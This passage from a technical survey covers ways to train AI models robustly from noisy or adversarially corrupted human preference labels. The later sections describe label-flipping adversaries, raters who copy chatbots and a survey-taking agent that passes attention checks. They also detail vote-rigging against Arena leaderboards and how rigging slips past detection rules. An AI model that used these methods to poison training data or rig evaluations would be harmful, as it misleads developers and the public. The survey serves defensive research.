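where p is the probability that the model gives the recorded choice. Suppose a model already favors the better answer with a probability of 90% on ten similar items, and two of the ten labels are flipped. Clean labels would pull the model further toward the better answers with a total force of 10 × 0.1 = 1. In ordinary DPO, the eight correct labels pull with 0.8 and the two wrong ones pull back with 1.8, a net force of 1 in the wrong direction. With ε = 0.2, robust DPO adds 0.33 to each label's pull. The correct labels now contribute 3.47 and the wrong ones 2.47, so the net force is 1 in the right direction, as it would be with clean data.

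Robust DPO requires the developer to set the noise rate in advance, without an answer key from which to calculate it. If three of the ten labels were wrong and the developer still assumed a noise rate of 20%, the net force would be 0.67 in the wrong direction. The method also increases the force of each wrong label and relies on correct labels elsewhere to cancel it out.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that robust DPO clearly beat both plain DPO and label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. Cao and colleagues later compared robust and plain DPO without added noise, and robust DPO scored lower with one base model (28.1% against 28.5%) and with another (37.3% against 40.8%).

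### RE-PO

RE-PO, the method from Cao and colleagues, estimates separately for each label how likely it is to be correct. It combines the model's probability p for the recorded choice with the rater's reliability η:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

The numerator is the chance that the recorded answer is really preferred and the rater reported it correctly. The denominator adds to this the chance that the other answer is preferred and the rater got it wrong. The method is in the same family as CrowdBT, but a language model supplies the preference probabilities, so it works even when each answer appears in only one pair.

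Suppose a rater is 90% reliable and the model gives their choice a probability of 5%. Then

w = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32

The label has a 32% chance of being correct. RE-PO then trains on both possible directions, weighted by their chances:

loss = −w × log p − (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

The resulting pull toward the recorded choice is w − p, or 0.32 − 0.05 = 0.27, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO. When η is above 0.5, meaning the rater is better than chance, w is always larger than p, so the pull can shrink toward zero but never reverse. Cao and colleagues write that the training direction reverses for a very noisy label, but this does not happen with labels from such a rater.

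After each batch, RE-PO moves the rater's reliability, η, a tenth of the way toward the average w of that rater's labels in the batch. If the average is 0.7, a reliability of 0.9 falls to 0.88. When the dataset has no rater identifiers, RE-PO treats all the labels as coming from one rater, and η becomes an estimate of the overall share of correct labels.

The methods differ most on labels that the model strongly rejects. The table shows a label's pull toward the recorded choice, with a noise rate of 10% for softening and robust DPO, λ = 0.5 for R³M, and η = 0.9 for RE-PO:

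| Score gap | Plain DPO | Softened label | Robust DPO | R³M | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Only RE-PO comes close to ignoring a label that strongly conflicts with the model's prediction. This helps if the label is a misclick, but it is a serious drawback if the rater noticed something the model missed.

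Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to DPO and three related training methods (IPO, SimPO and CPO), using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as base models. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points across all eight combinations of method and base model. The largest gain was for DPO with Mistral, from 28.5% to 35.5%. Plain label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations.

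The seven-point gain depends heavily on the settings. Starting η at 0.9 gave 35.5%, but starting it at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave only about 31%. Updating η more slowly, by a hundredth of the difference each time, gave 30.1%. The main results use the best-performing settings, so a developer who can't tune the method on the same benchmark should expect a smaller gain. In addition, the data in these tests was labeled by reward models rather than people.

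The test on MultiPref is more relevant to human feedback, since the dataset has labels from 227 identified people and RE-PO could estimate how reliable each one was. The length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% with plain DPO to 31.8% with RE-PO on Mistral, and from 36.7% to 41.1% on Llama 3. RE-PO wasn't compared with a version that treats everyone as one rater, so the result doesn't show how much the separate reliability estimates helped.

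*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) retested RE-PO on UltraFeedback, with mixed results. RE-PO beat plain DPO on six of seven benchmarks with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but lost on six of seven with the 7-billion-parameter version, where its win rates were as low as 36.5%. Cho and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have tuned RE-PO less carefully. They also started from models with only basic instruction training, whereas Cao and colleagues started from more polished chat models, so RE-PO may need a model that can already judge responses well.

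The competing method allows a label to be correct, reversed or a tie. For a likely tie, it pushes the two responses' scores together instead of favoring one response. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO, against 55.5% for the next-best method. But it measures each score gap relative to the recent average. If the average gap is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, it treats a gap of 0.5 as evidence that the label is reversed, even though the model scores the response the label prefers higher.

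### Weighting items by reliable agreement

When several raters have judged each item, the developer can use their agreement as well as a model's judgment. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces RGPO, which does this before training the language model. RGPO fits the Dawid–Skene model with three possible true answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie), relabels each item with the most likely answer, and drops the ties.

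RGPO then gives more weight to items on which reliable raters agree. Each rater's reliability is their average accuracy over the three possible answers. Suppose raters with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 prefer A, and another with 0.6 prefers B. Answer A gets (0.8 + 0.6) / 2.0 = 70% of the reliability-weighted vote. The consensus score is

s = 1 + 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.12

A unanimous vote scores 1 and an even split scores 0. RGPO turns s into a training weight with the formula

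weight = (tanh(s / λ) + 1) / 2

With λ = 1, this item gets a weight of 0.56, a unanimous item gets 0.88, and an evenly split one gets 0.50. The weighting is mild because a unanimous item never counts more than twice as much as an evenly split one, whatever the value of λ.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on a version of HelpSteer2 with several ratings per item, using two base models and three training methods. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all 12 combinations, though by less than one point in three of them. With DPO and Llama 3 on MultiPref, it rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain, from 28.6% to 40.3%, came on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, where ordinary training had left the model worse than before. HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so the researchers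 treated all ratings stored in the same position as coming from one rater. Each reliability estimated there may therefore describe a mixture of people.

Most of the benefit came from the new labels, as the length-controlled win rates for DPO with Llama 3 on MultiPref show:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary combined labels | 35.6% |
| Ordinary combined labels, weighted by consensus | 35.8% |
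| Dawid–Skene labels, unweighted | 37.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, weighted by consensus | 38.3% |

But the Dawid–Skene step also produced more ties, which were dropped from training. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, so some of the gain may come from removing contested items rather than from correcting labels.

To test whether filtering alone explains the gain, Huang and colleagues deleted the items on which raters had reported the least confidence and kept the ordinary labels for the rest. The win rate was 36.1%, so deleting low-confidence items doesn't explain the whole gain. On Arena-Hard, however, this filter scored 45.2%, almost the same as the 45.4% for unweighted Dawid–Skene labels. A more direct test would delete exactly the items that RGPO deletes and keep the ordinary labels for the rest.

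### When a model judges its own training data

RE-PO, R³M and many filters judge labels with the same model that is learning from them. This works if the model learns the main pattern in the labels before it memorizes individual mistakes. But if that pattern is wrong, the method treats the correct labels as errors.

Suppose a dataset contains many similar programming questions on which 80% of raters prefer a long answer, and the other 20% notice that it doesn't work. An ordinary model learns to give the long answer a probability of 80%. If RE-PO holds reliability at 90%, it assumes that some of the dissent is error, and the probability that best fits the same labels rises to 87.5%:

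0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8

An 80–20 split of opinion and a unanimous preference reported with 20% error produce the same labels, so these items can't show which reliability is right. If the method fixes reliability at 80%, the best fit is that 100% of people share the majority preference, and the method treats every dissenting label as a mistake.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds each rater's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are already correct, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. In experiments with artificial noise, RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the known noise levels. The noise was random flips, which are the easy case because they contain no consistent wrong pattern for the model to learn.

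Xu, Ye and colleagues try to account for hard items by letting the chance of a flipped label depend on the length of the answers, how predictable their text is, and the score gap between them. They prove that training finds the right preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that their procedure finds the right flip probabilities if the preferences are right, so each proof assumes the other's conclusion.

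A model used to check the labels it was trained on may have memorized their errors. A developer can avoid this by training the model on half the data and using it to check the labels in the other half. But if raters made the same mistake in both halves, the model will still count that mistake as correct. Public reward models can provide a separate check, but they have their own biases.

Correct labels on rare items are especially likely to be discounted. If only a few items involve an unusual programming language, a model may score them by length or tone. When it gives a careful rater's choice a probability of 10%, RE-PO with η = 0.9 cuts the label's pull from 0.9 to 0.4, and a filter might delete the label. The model then has less chance to correct its error.

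### Removing mistakes or removing difficult items

Deleting labels from a dataset can produce a better model even if few of the deleted labels were wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested this by comparing correcting labels with removing difficult items. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and measured its loss on each item in the other half. They did this for three different splits and defined difficult items as those with the highest average loss.

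On UltraFeedback, they compared plain DPO with three alternatives. One flipped the labels that a separate reward model considered wrong, another softened every label, and another trained only on the easier half of the items. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| Flip suspected errors | 15.4% | 19.1% |
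| Soften every label | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| Train on the easier half | 27.1% | 24.9% |

Flipping suspected errors added less than one point, while dropping the harder half added 12.0 and 6.7 points. In a separate test on a smaller dataset, Gao, Li and colleagues flipped the hardest 40% of labels, but those items still lowered performance. Most of the hardest items are therefore probably labeled correctly, though a substantial minority could be wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping all of the hardest labels would leave 70% wrong, while deleting them would remove every error among them.

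Comparing model sizes gives better evidence that difficulty matters apart from labeling errors. On the same smaller dataset, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best when trained on the easiest 64% of the items, and a 14-billion-parameter version did best with 81%. If the excluded items were simply mislabeled, they should be about equally useless to both models. A larger model may also tolerate noise better, which could explain some of the difference.

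These results may understate the value of correcting human mistakes, because an AI model labeled UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues found far fewer suspect labels there than in HH-RLHF, so there was less to gain from correction. Still, even many random errors do limited harm to a reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones lowered accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 76%. A gain much larger than the likely damage from wrong labels probably has another cause, such as easier items, better prompts or a lucky training run.

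Researchers also disagree about whether to remove hard items. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest score gaps because the model learns the most from them. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also keeps such pairs but trains on them differently. The disagreement arises partly because "difficult" has two meanings. When the gap is near zero, the model scores the two responses almost equally, while the hardest items in the ranking by Gao, Li and colleagues are those where the model predicts the opposite label with high confidence. Those items include both misclicks on obvious items and correct labels on questions the model gets wrong.

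## Combining ratings so that no rater can move the result far

Filters and reliability estimates have to identify the bad labels or raters, and they do harm when they pick the wrong ones. A developer can skip that step by combining the ratings in a way that limits how far any one rater can move the result.

Suppose seven people score an answer 70, 72, 74, 75, 76, 78 and 80, which gives a mean of 75. Three more people then score it zero. The mean falls to 52.5, but the median (the middle value) falls only from 75 to 73. The median falls by the same two points whether those three raters are dishonest, careless, or the only people who noticed that the answer is wrong.

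### Mean, trimmed mean and median

The breakdown point of a summary statistic is the smallest share of bad inputs that can move it arbitrarily far. For the mean of a large group, it is practically zero, because one extreme value is enough. A scale from 0 to 100 limits how extreme a rating can be, but a tenth of the raters can still shift the mean by up to ten points.

The median has a breakdown point of 50%. Adding six zeros to the seven original scores gives a median of 70, which is still one of the original scores, but adding eight gives a median of zero.

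A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the scores from each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is the share it drops from each end. The table applies each summary to the ten scores above. The last column gives how many extra ratings each summary needs to match the mean's precision when every rater is honest, assuming a large group with bell-shaped scores.

| Summary | Result with three zeros | Breakdown point | Extra ratings if everyone is honest |
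|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52.5 | 0% | None |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 55.6 | 10% | 6% |
| Trimmed mean, 30% from each end | 72.8 | 30% | 25% |
| Median | 73 | 50% | 57% |

A developer who expects only a few bad ratings can therefore get cheap protection from light trimming.

The median is steady only when honest raters roughly agree. If five people score an answer 20 and five score it 80, the median and mean are both 50. One more score of 80 moves the median to 80 but the mean only to 52.7.

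### Why comparisons are harder to protect

A pairwise comparison has only two possible values, so the median of several comparisons is the majority's choice. Two bad raters are enough to decide the result when an item has three labels, and one is enough when it has only one label, as is common in preference data.

Assigning raters to items at random makes it harder for dishonest raters to control the result. If 10% of raters are dishonest and the software randomly assigns three raters to each item, dishonest raters will form a majority on only 2.8% of items. But if raters choose what to judge, two who work together can decide the result for any item they like.

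A developer can also use a version of the Bradley–Terry model to turn each rater's comparisons into scores, and then combine the scores. This provides more information for the median, but each rater has to compare enough items to produce usable scores, and most items may still have only a few raters.

### Tournesol: a fixed limit per rater

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed a method for such sites. They point out that the median offers no protection on a video that no honest person has rated, since a single dishonest rater can then choose the score. Their alternative, the quadratically regularized median, is the value z that minimizes

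z² / (2L) + sum over raters of |z − the rater's score|

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term pulls the combined score toward zero with strength z / L. Each rater pulls with strength at most 1, however extreme their score. With L = 0.1, a single rater moves a video's combined score from 0 to 0.1, whether they rate it 5 or 500. In general, F dishonest raters can't move the combined score by more than F × L.

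The limit applies to honest raters too. If everyone agrees that a video deserves a 5, its score is only 1 after ten people have rated it and reaches 5 after 50 have. A score near zero can therefore mean that a video is mediocre or that few people have rated it.

Raters also use scales differently, so one person's 5 may be another's 2. The full method, called Mehestan, first puts raters on a common scale by comparing their scores on items that they have both rated, and it limits each person's influence on this step as well. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a preference that all raters share if any two raters have scored at least two items in common, giving each a different score, and every item has more than this many raters:

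(8 / L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest gap)²

For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L = 0.1, that is 1,280 raters per item, but the method can work with far fewer. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, setting L to 0.1 made the results only slightly less accurate when everyone was honest and clearly better when some raters were malicious. When raters had very few items in common, however, a simpler median without the common scale did better.

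*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that Tournesol has used since September 2023, which adds a defense against fake accounts. People with an email address from an approved organization get a full vote, and others can earn voting power when trusted users vouch for them. For each video, the software limits the extra voting power of insufficiently trusted accounts to two votes plus 10% of the trusted total. If trusted raters have ten votes on a video, a thousand fake accounts get at most three votes between them, which can move the score by at most 0.3.

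Tournesol also aims for roughly the 20th percentile of the ratings instead of the median, so it gives low ratings four times the weight of high ones. A video that half the raters love and half hate therefore scores worse than one that everybody likes. The formula printed in *Solidago* reverses the two weights needed for this.

In simulations, a tight limit gave better results when many users were untrustworthy, and a looser one was more accurate when most were trustworthy. By 2024, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons among 35,000 videos, so each video had appeared in about 11 on average. This shows that the method can run at scale, but not that its scores are good, because there is no answer key for which videos deserve recommending.

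### Community Notes: agreement between opposing camps

On the social network X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The rating algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced, favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

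Here μ is the overall average and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two f values describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two match. i(note) is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. X publishes a note if this term is at least 0.40 and the note passes several other checks. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm learns whatever viewpoints best account for the differences in how people vote. It isn't given labels for who is liberal or conservative.

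Suppose μ and generosity add up to 0.3 for every rater, and the raters form two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If both camps rate a note as helpful, the best fit is i(note) = 0.7 and f(note) = 0. If the first camp rates it as helpful and the second as not helpful, the best fit is i(note) = 0.2 and f(note) = 0.5, so X doesn't publish the note. In this simplified version, the result is the same whether the first camp has ten raters or a thousand.

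The real algorithm also pulls its estimates toward zero, much as Tournesol does. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows what this means for a note with k ratings:

i(note) = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here r is the note's average rating after subtracting what each rater's generosity and viewpoint explain. A note with r = 0.7 needs 12 ratings to reach a score of 0.40, and one with r = 0.5 needs 36. A single rating can raise the first note's score only to 0.07.

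This caution keeps many notes from appearing. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the core algorithm's other requirements and found that 33.7% would eventually reach 0.40 if they kept receiving similar ratings. But among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from eligible raters after the first day. Some of these notes might have lost support as more people rated them, so holding them all back was not necessarily wrong.

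Laprevotte also tested a rule that depends less on the number of ratings. It publishes a note if its ratings are at least as favorable, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. The note must still qualify if one strongly negative rating is added. In a replay of 857,256 notes, the rule published 75.4% of the notes X had published and 35,945 others. When both published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Randomly sampled raters found the additional notes about as helpful as those only X had published. X may therefore be more cautious than necessary, but a replay can't show how dishonest raters would adapt to the new rule.

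Requiring agreement between camps makes manipulation harder but not impossible. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if the core formula were the only safeguard, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. X now calculates a second score for each note, using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much.

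*Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X uses only one viewpoint dimension, to avoid fitting noise. A single dimension may suit political disagreements better than disagreements about chatbot answers, where raters might disagree about length on one item and tone on the next.

### When an adversary controls part of the training data

Tournesol and Community Notes combine several ratings of the same item. Preference datasets often have only one rating per item, so the developer has to protect against bad ratings when fitting the reward model. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study an adversary who controls a share ε of the dataset and can flip labels or alter the recorded features of the answers after seeing all the data. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 5%, the adversary can pick the 500 comparisons where a change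 does the most damage, which is usually much more than 500 random errors would do.

The method resembles a trimmed mean. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the share 1 − ε of the labels that fit it best. The algorithm drops the labels that fit the current scores worst, refits the scores to the rest, and repeats until the fit barely improves. The developer then trains on the resulting rewards with a learning method that can also tolerate corrupted data. If the data cover some features poorly, the algorithm also looks for a model that performs well even under the least favorable rewards consistent with the labels.

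Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. The limits depend on how well the comparisons cover the features that affect people's preferences. If the responses being compared rarely differ in humor, for example, a few corrupted labels can determine how much weight the model gives to humor.

| What the comparisons cover | Growth of the error bound | Effect of cutting ε from 16% to 1% |
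|---|---|---|
| Every feature well | Nearly in proportion to ε | About 7 times smaller |
| The features that distinguish the best model's answers | ε^(1/4) when ε is small | 2 times smaller |
| The same, with a further condition on the best model's average features | √ε | 4 times smaller |

For a fixed ε, collecting more data doesn't reduce the bound to zero. The √ε bound also grows in proportion to d^(3/2), where d is the number of features. With 100 features, that factor is 1,000, so the bound may be too loose to be useful unless ε is tiny. The developer has to choose ε in advance, and the proofs cover only linear rewards. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave tests on language models to future work.

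A stronger result is possible if the adversary can flip only a limited number of labels, however many the developer collects. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyzes a system that learns over K rounds. In each round, the system tries a course of action and receives one label comparing it with a fixed reference. An adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total.

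The method gives less weight to comparisons about features that it knows little about, because a flipped label does the most damage there:

weight = min(1, χ / u)

u measures the uncertainty, and χ is a limit the developer sets. With χ = 0.5 and u = 2, a comparison gets a weight of 0.25. No flip can contribute more than χ to the error in the estimate, so C flips can contribute at most χ × C.

When transitions are known and the aim is good average performance, the total loss over K rounds, compared with always acting optimally, is at most about

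(d / κ) × (√K + C)

up to logarithmic factors. The number κ reflects how strongly choices respond to differences in reward. The cost of corruption is proportional to C and hardly depends on K, so the average loss per round approaches zero if C stays fixed. As with the error bound for R³M, that isn't true if the adversary flips a fixed share of the labels.

Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated task with 6,000 rounds and 20 flipped labels, where the aim was to improve the worst 20% of outcomes. Its total loss was 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a robust method that weighted all comparisons equally. A method that assumed no corruption sometimes had a lower loss because it allowed for less uncertainty, so in this task protecting against the worst case could add more loss than the attack did. However, that method's uncertainty estimates were wrong when the adversary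 flipped many labels.

### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may want to influence the model rather than damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a rater can gain by exaggerating. In its example, two raters value different features, which we can call detail and humor. Style A offers 0.5 of each, while style B offers 0.75 of detail and no humor. If the developer adds up the raters' honest values, A wins by 1 to 0.75, and the rater who wants detail gets 0.5.

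That rater can do better by pretending to dislike humor as much as they like detail, for example by voting against funny answers. The reported total for A falls to 0.5, so the developer chooses B. The rater then gets 0.75, while the true total for both raters drops from 1 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one strategic rater makes the result almost arbitrarily bad.

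Raters have much less to gain from exaggerating when their ratings are combined by median instead of mean. Suppose three raters place weights of 0, 1 and 1 on humor. If the first claims a weight of −100, the mean drops from 0.67 to −32.7, but the median stays at 1. The proposed algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, relies on medians rather than paying raters to be honest. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons and takes the median for each feature separately. To allow for estimation error, it then picks the model that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data.

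With n comparisons from each rater and d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κ × √(d / n)

In this formula, κ is larger when the rater's items cover some features poorly. Four times as many comparisons per rater would halve the possible gain. The result can still fall short of the best possible average across raters. With k raters and good coverage, the bound on this shortfall is roughly proportional to

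√(d / k) + k × √(d / n)

The first term arises because the median differs from the mean, and it shrinks as more raters take part. The second term grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant when that number doubles, each rater has to supply four times as many comparisons, for a total of eight times as many.

These guarantees hold only if the model can adjust every feature independently. The two styles in the example violate this condition because more detail means giving up humor. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without such an assumption, any method under which no rater can gain by lying may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data.

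The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a voting rule always picks a single winner and never rewards lying, then either it always follows one particular voter or at most two options can ever win. Suppose ten raters each have a different favorite, worth 1 to them, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99. Every other option is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice is worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favorite, which is worth only about 1 in total.

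### What protection costs when everyone is honest

Robust training can distort the results even when nobody has tampered with the labels. Suppose every item has a true score gap of 1 between its two answers, so 73 of 100 honest labels favor the better answer. A developer who uses the trimmed fit from Mandal and colleagues to guard against 10% corruption leaves out the ten labels that fit worst. All ten come from the 27 labels for the worse answer, so the split changes from 73–27 to 73–17. The estimated gap rises from 1 to 1.46, which means the model still favors the better answer but is too confident about it.

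The strategyproof algorithm can also lose accuracy when all raters are honest and want exactly the same thing. Its error bound is then proportional to k × √(d / n). If the developer pooled everyone's labels instead, the bound would be the same as for a single rater with k × n comparisons, which is proportional to √(d / (k × n)). For ten raters, the robust bound is about 32 times as large as the pooled one, and matching the pooled bound would take about 1,000 times as many labels. Both bounds are worst-case limits, so the difference in practice could be much smaller.

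## Raters who automate, collude or answer strategically

Robust summaries limit the influence of each rater, but a group that gives the same answers can still outvote everyone else. Such a group can also pass the earlier checks, which look for raters who contradict themselves or disagree with others. Raters may do neither if they copy a chatbot's verdicts, agree on their answers beforehand, or all follow a simple rule because it pays well.

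### Raters who hand the work to an AI

A rater can paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and submit whichever one it picks. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero surveyed people from a popular platform for research participants, and 34% reported using AI to help them answer open-ended questions. Preference raters choose between answers rather than write them, so their rate of AI use could be quite different.

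Attention checks offer little protection against AI agents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that fills in surveys by itself. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. These results don't show how many people use such agents.

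Golden questions have the same weakness, because a question with a clear answer is easy for a chatbot too. Comparing raters with one another may favor those who cheat. The AI judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, so in a crowd of ordinary raters, someone who copies a chatbot could look better than a careful expert. Two raters who copy the same chatbot also share its mistakes, so the three-way formula overrates both.

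If a rater uses a chatbot to label items, repeating some items with the answers swapped may expose the chatbot's position bias. Software can also record whether the rater copies the text or leaves the page. But the rater can get around the first check by asking the chatbot about both orders, and the second by using another device.

A developer can also have several common chatbots judge the same items and count how often each rater agrees with each chatbot. If careful raters agree with a chatbot on about 70 of 100 items, a rater who agrees on 95 is worth checking. This works only if the developer guesses roughly which model the rater uses, and some honest raters may make the same choices on their own.

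Written explanations provide more evidence of automation than a choice between A and B. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers to tell whether a particular model had written a reply. Using only word counts, the classifiers were right 92% to 96% of the time on English prompts. A developer could ask raters to explain some of their choices and compare the explanations with what chatbots write for the same items. However, the classifiers only told models apart, and distinguishing a chatbot's two-sentence explanation from a person's could be harder.

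### Coordinated votes on public leaderboards

People who can recognize a model by its style can also distort public leaderboards. Arena hides model names until after the vote, but someone who recognizes a favorite can still vote for it every time it appears. Developers have a motive to cheat because a high rank is good publicity.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated how many false votes this would take by adding them to a simulated leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. They assumed that the attacker recognized the favored model 95% of the time and otherwise didn't vote:

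| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The researchers write that an attacker needs fewer than 1,000 votes to move a model by one place, but their own results for the top five models range from 163 to 3,125 votes. The attacker has to enter many more prompts than votes because the site picks models at random, and each appears in only about 1.5% of comparisons.

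*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a favored model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. Bradley–Terry scores all depend on one another, so a false vote between two other models can lower a rival's score. When the attacker manipulated every vote in 20,000 extra comparisons, the favored model rose about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker manipulated only the comparisons that included it. The model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in the comparisons. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users reduced the gains by only about one place.

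*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10% more votes moved some models up 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. Moving a model up two or three places took about 2,000 added votes, less than 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of close competitors were the easiest to move.

The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so at the same ratio, gaining two or three places would take around 100,000. Its coding and search rankings have about as many votes as the dataset Fleisig and colleagues used, so they are much easier to manipulate.

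Some manipulation requires no false votes. If a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote honestly. In the simulations, extra prompts in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th place. No check on rater reliability would catch this, because every vote reflects a real preference. Developers can also raise a model's rank by submitting other models that lose to it but beat its rivals. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen existing model raised some models by as many as 15 places, and combining this with selected prompts raised one by 45.

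### What the defenses achieve

The simplest defense is to make manipulation expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate its cost as

cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of recognizing the model

Without defenses, an attacker needs only one account and spends about $440, nearly all of it on building the classifier. If the site limits each account to 100 prompts, an attacker who needs 206,000 prompts needs 2,060 accounts. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or social media profile makes each account harder to get.

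The site can also ignore votes on previously used prompts, so the attacker has to build a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. Moving a model from fifth place to first then costs about $7,000 more if the rule covers only prompts that lead to a vote, and about $450,000 more if it covers every prompt. A model's owner may avoid this cost by recognizing the model from a hidden watermark or a log of its answers.

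Other defenses look for suspicious voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compare each person's votes with what the current ratings predict and flag anyone whose record would occur less than 1% of the time by chance. This catches an attacker who always supports one model and otherwise votes randomly, but not one who otherwise follows the public ranking. They therefore suggest adding random errors to the published ratings, so that an attacker who copies the altered ranking is easier to detect. Larger errors improve detection but make the public ranking less accurate.

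By design, this test also flags about one honest voter in a hundred. It needs many votes from the same person, so it would work better if accounts persisted across Arena's short sessions.

Min and colleagues tested other rules and found ways around each one. One rule suspended anyone who gave the same response, such as a tie or no vote, in 100 comparisons in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from a strategy of not voting whenever the favored model was absent, but an attacker can avoid suspension by voting randomly in those cases. The statistical test worked well against an attacker who manipulated every vote, but when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

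They also tried discarding individual votes that contradict the existing ratings. Even when the filter removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, the model being promoted gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under a much looser filter. Like the trimmed fit in the previous section, such a filter distorts honest results and can make a 75–25 preference look unanimous.

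To limit the effect of added models, Fleisig and colleagues give more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This reduced the largest possible gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81 places. To limit the effect of selected prompts, they suggest grouping prompts by language or topic and giving each group equal weight. This could make the problem worse when a group is small, because each of its votes counts for more. If one language has 50 votes and another has 50,000, each vote in the smaller group counts 1,000 times as much.

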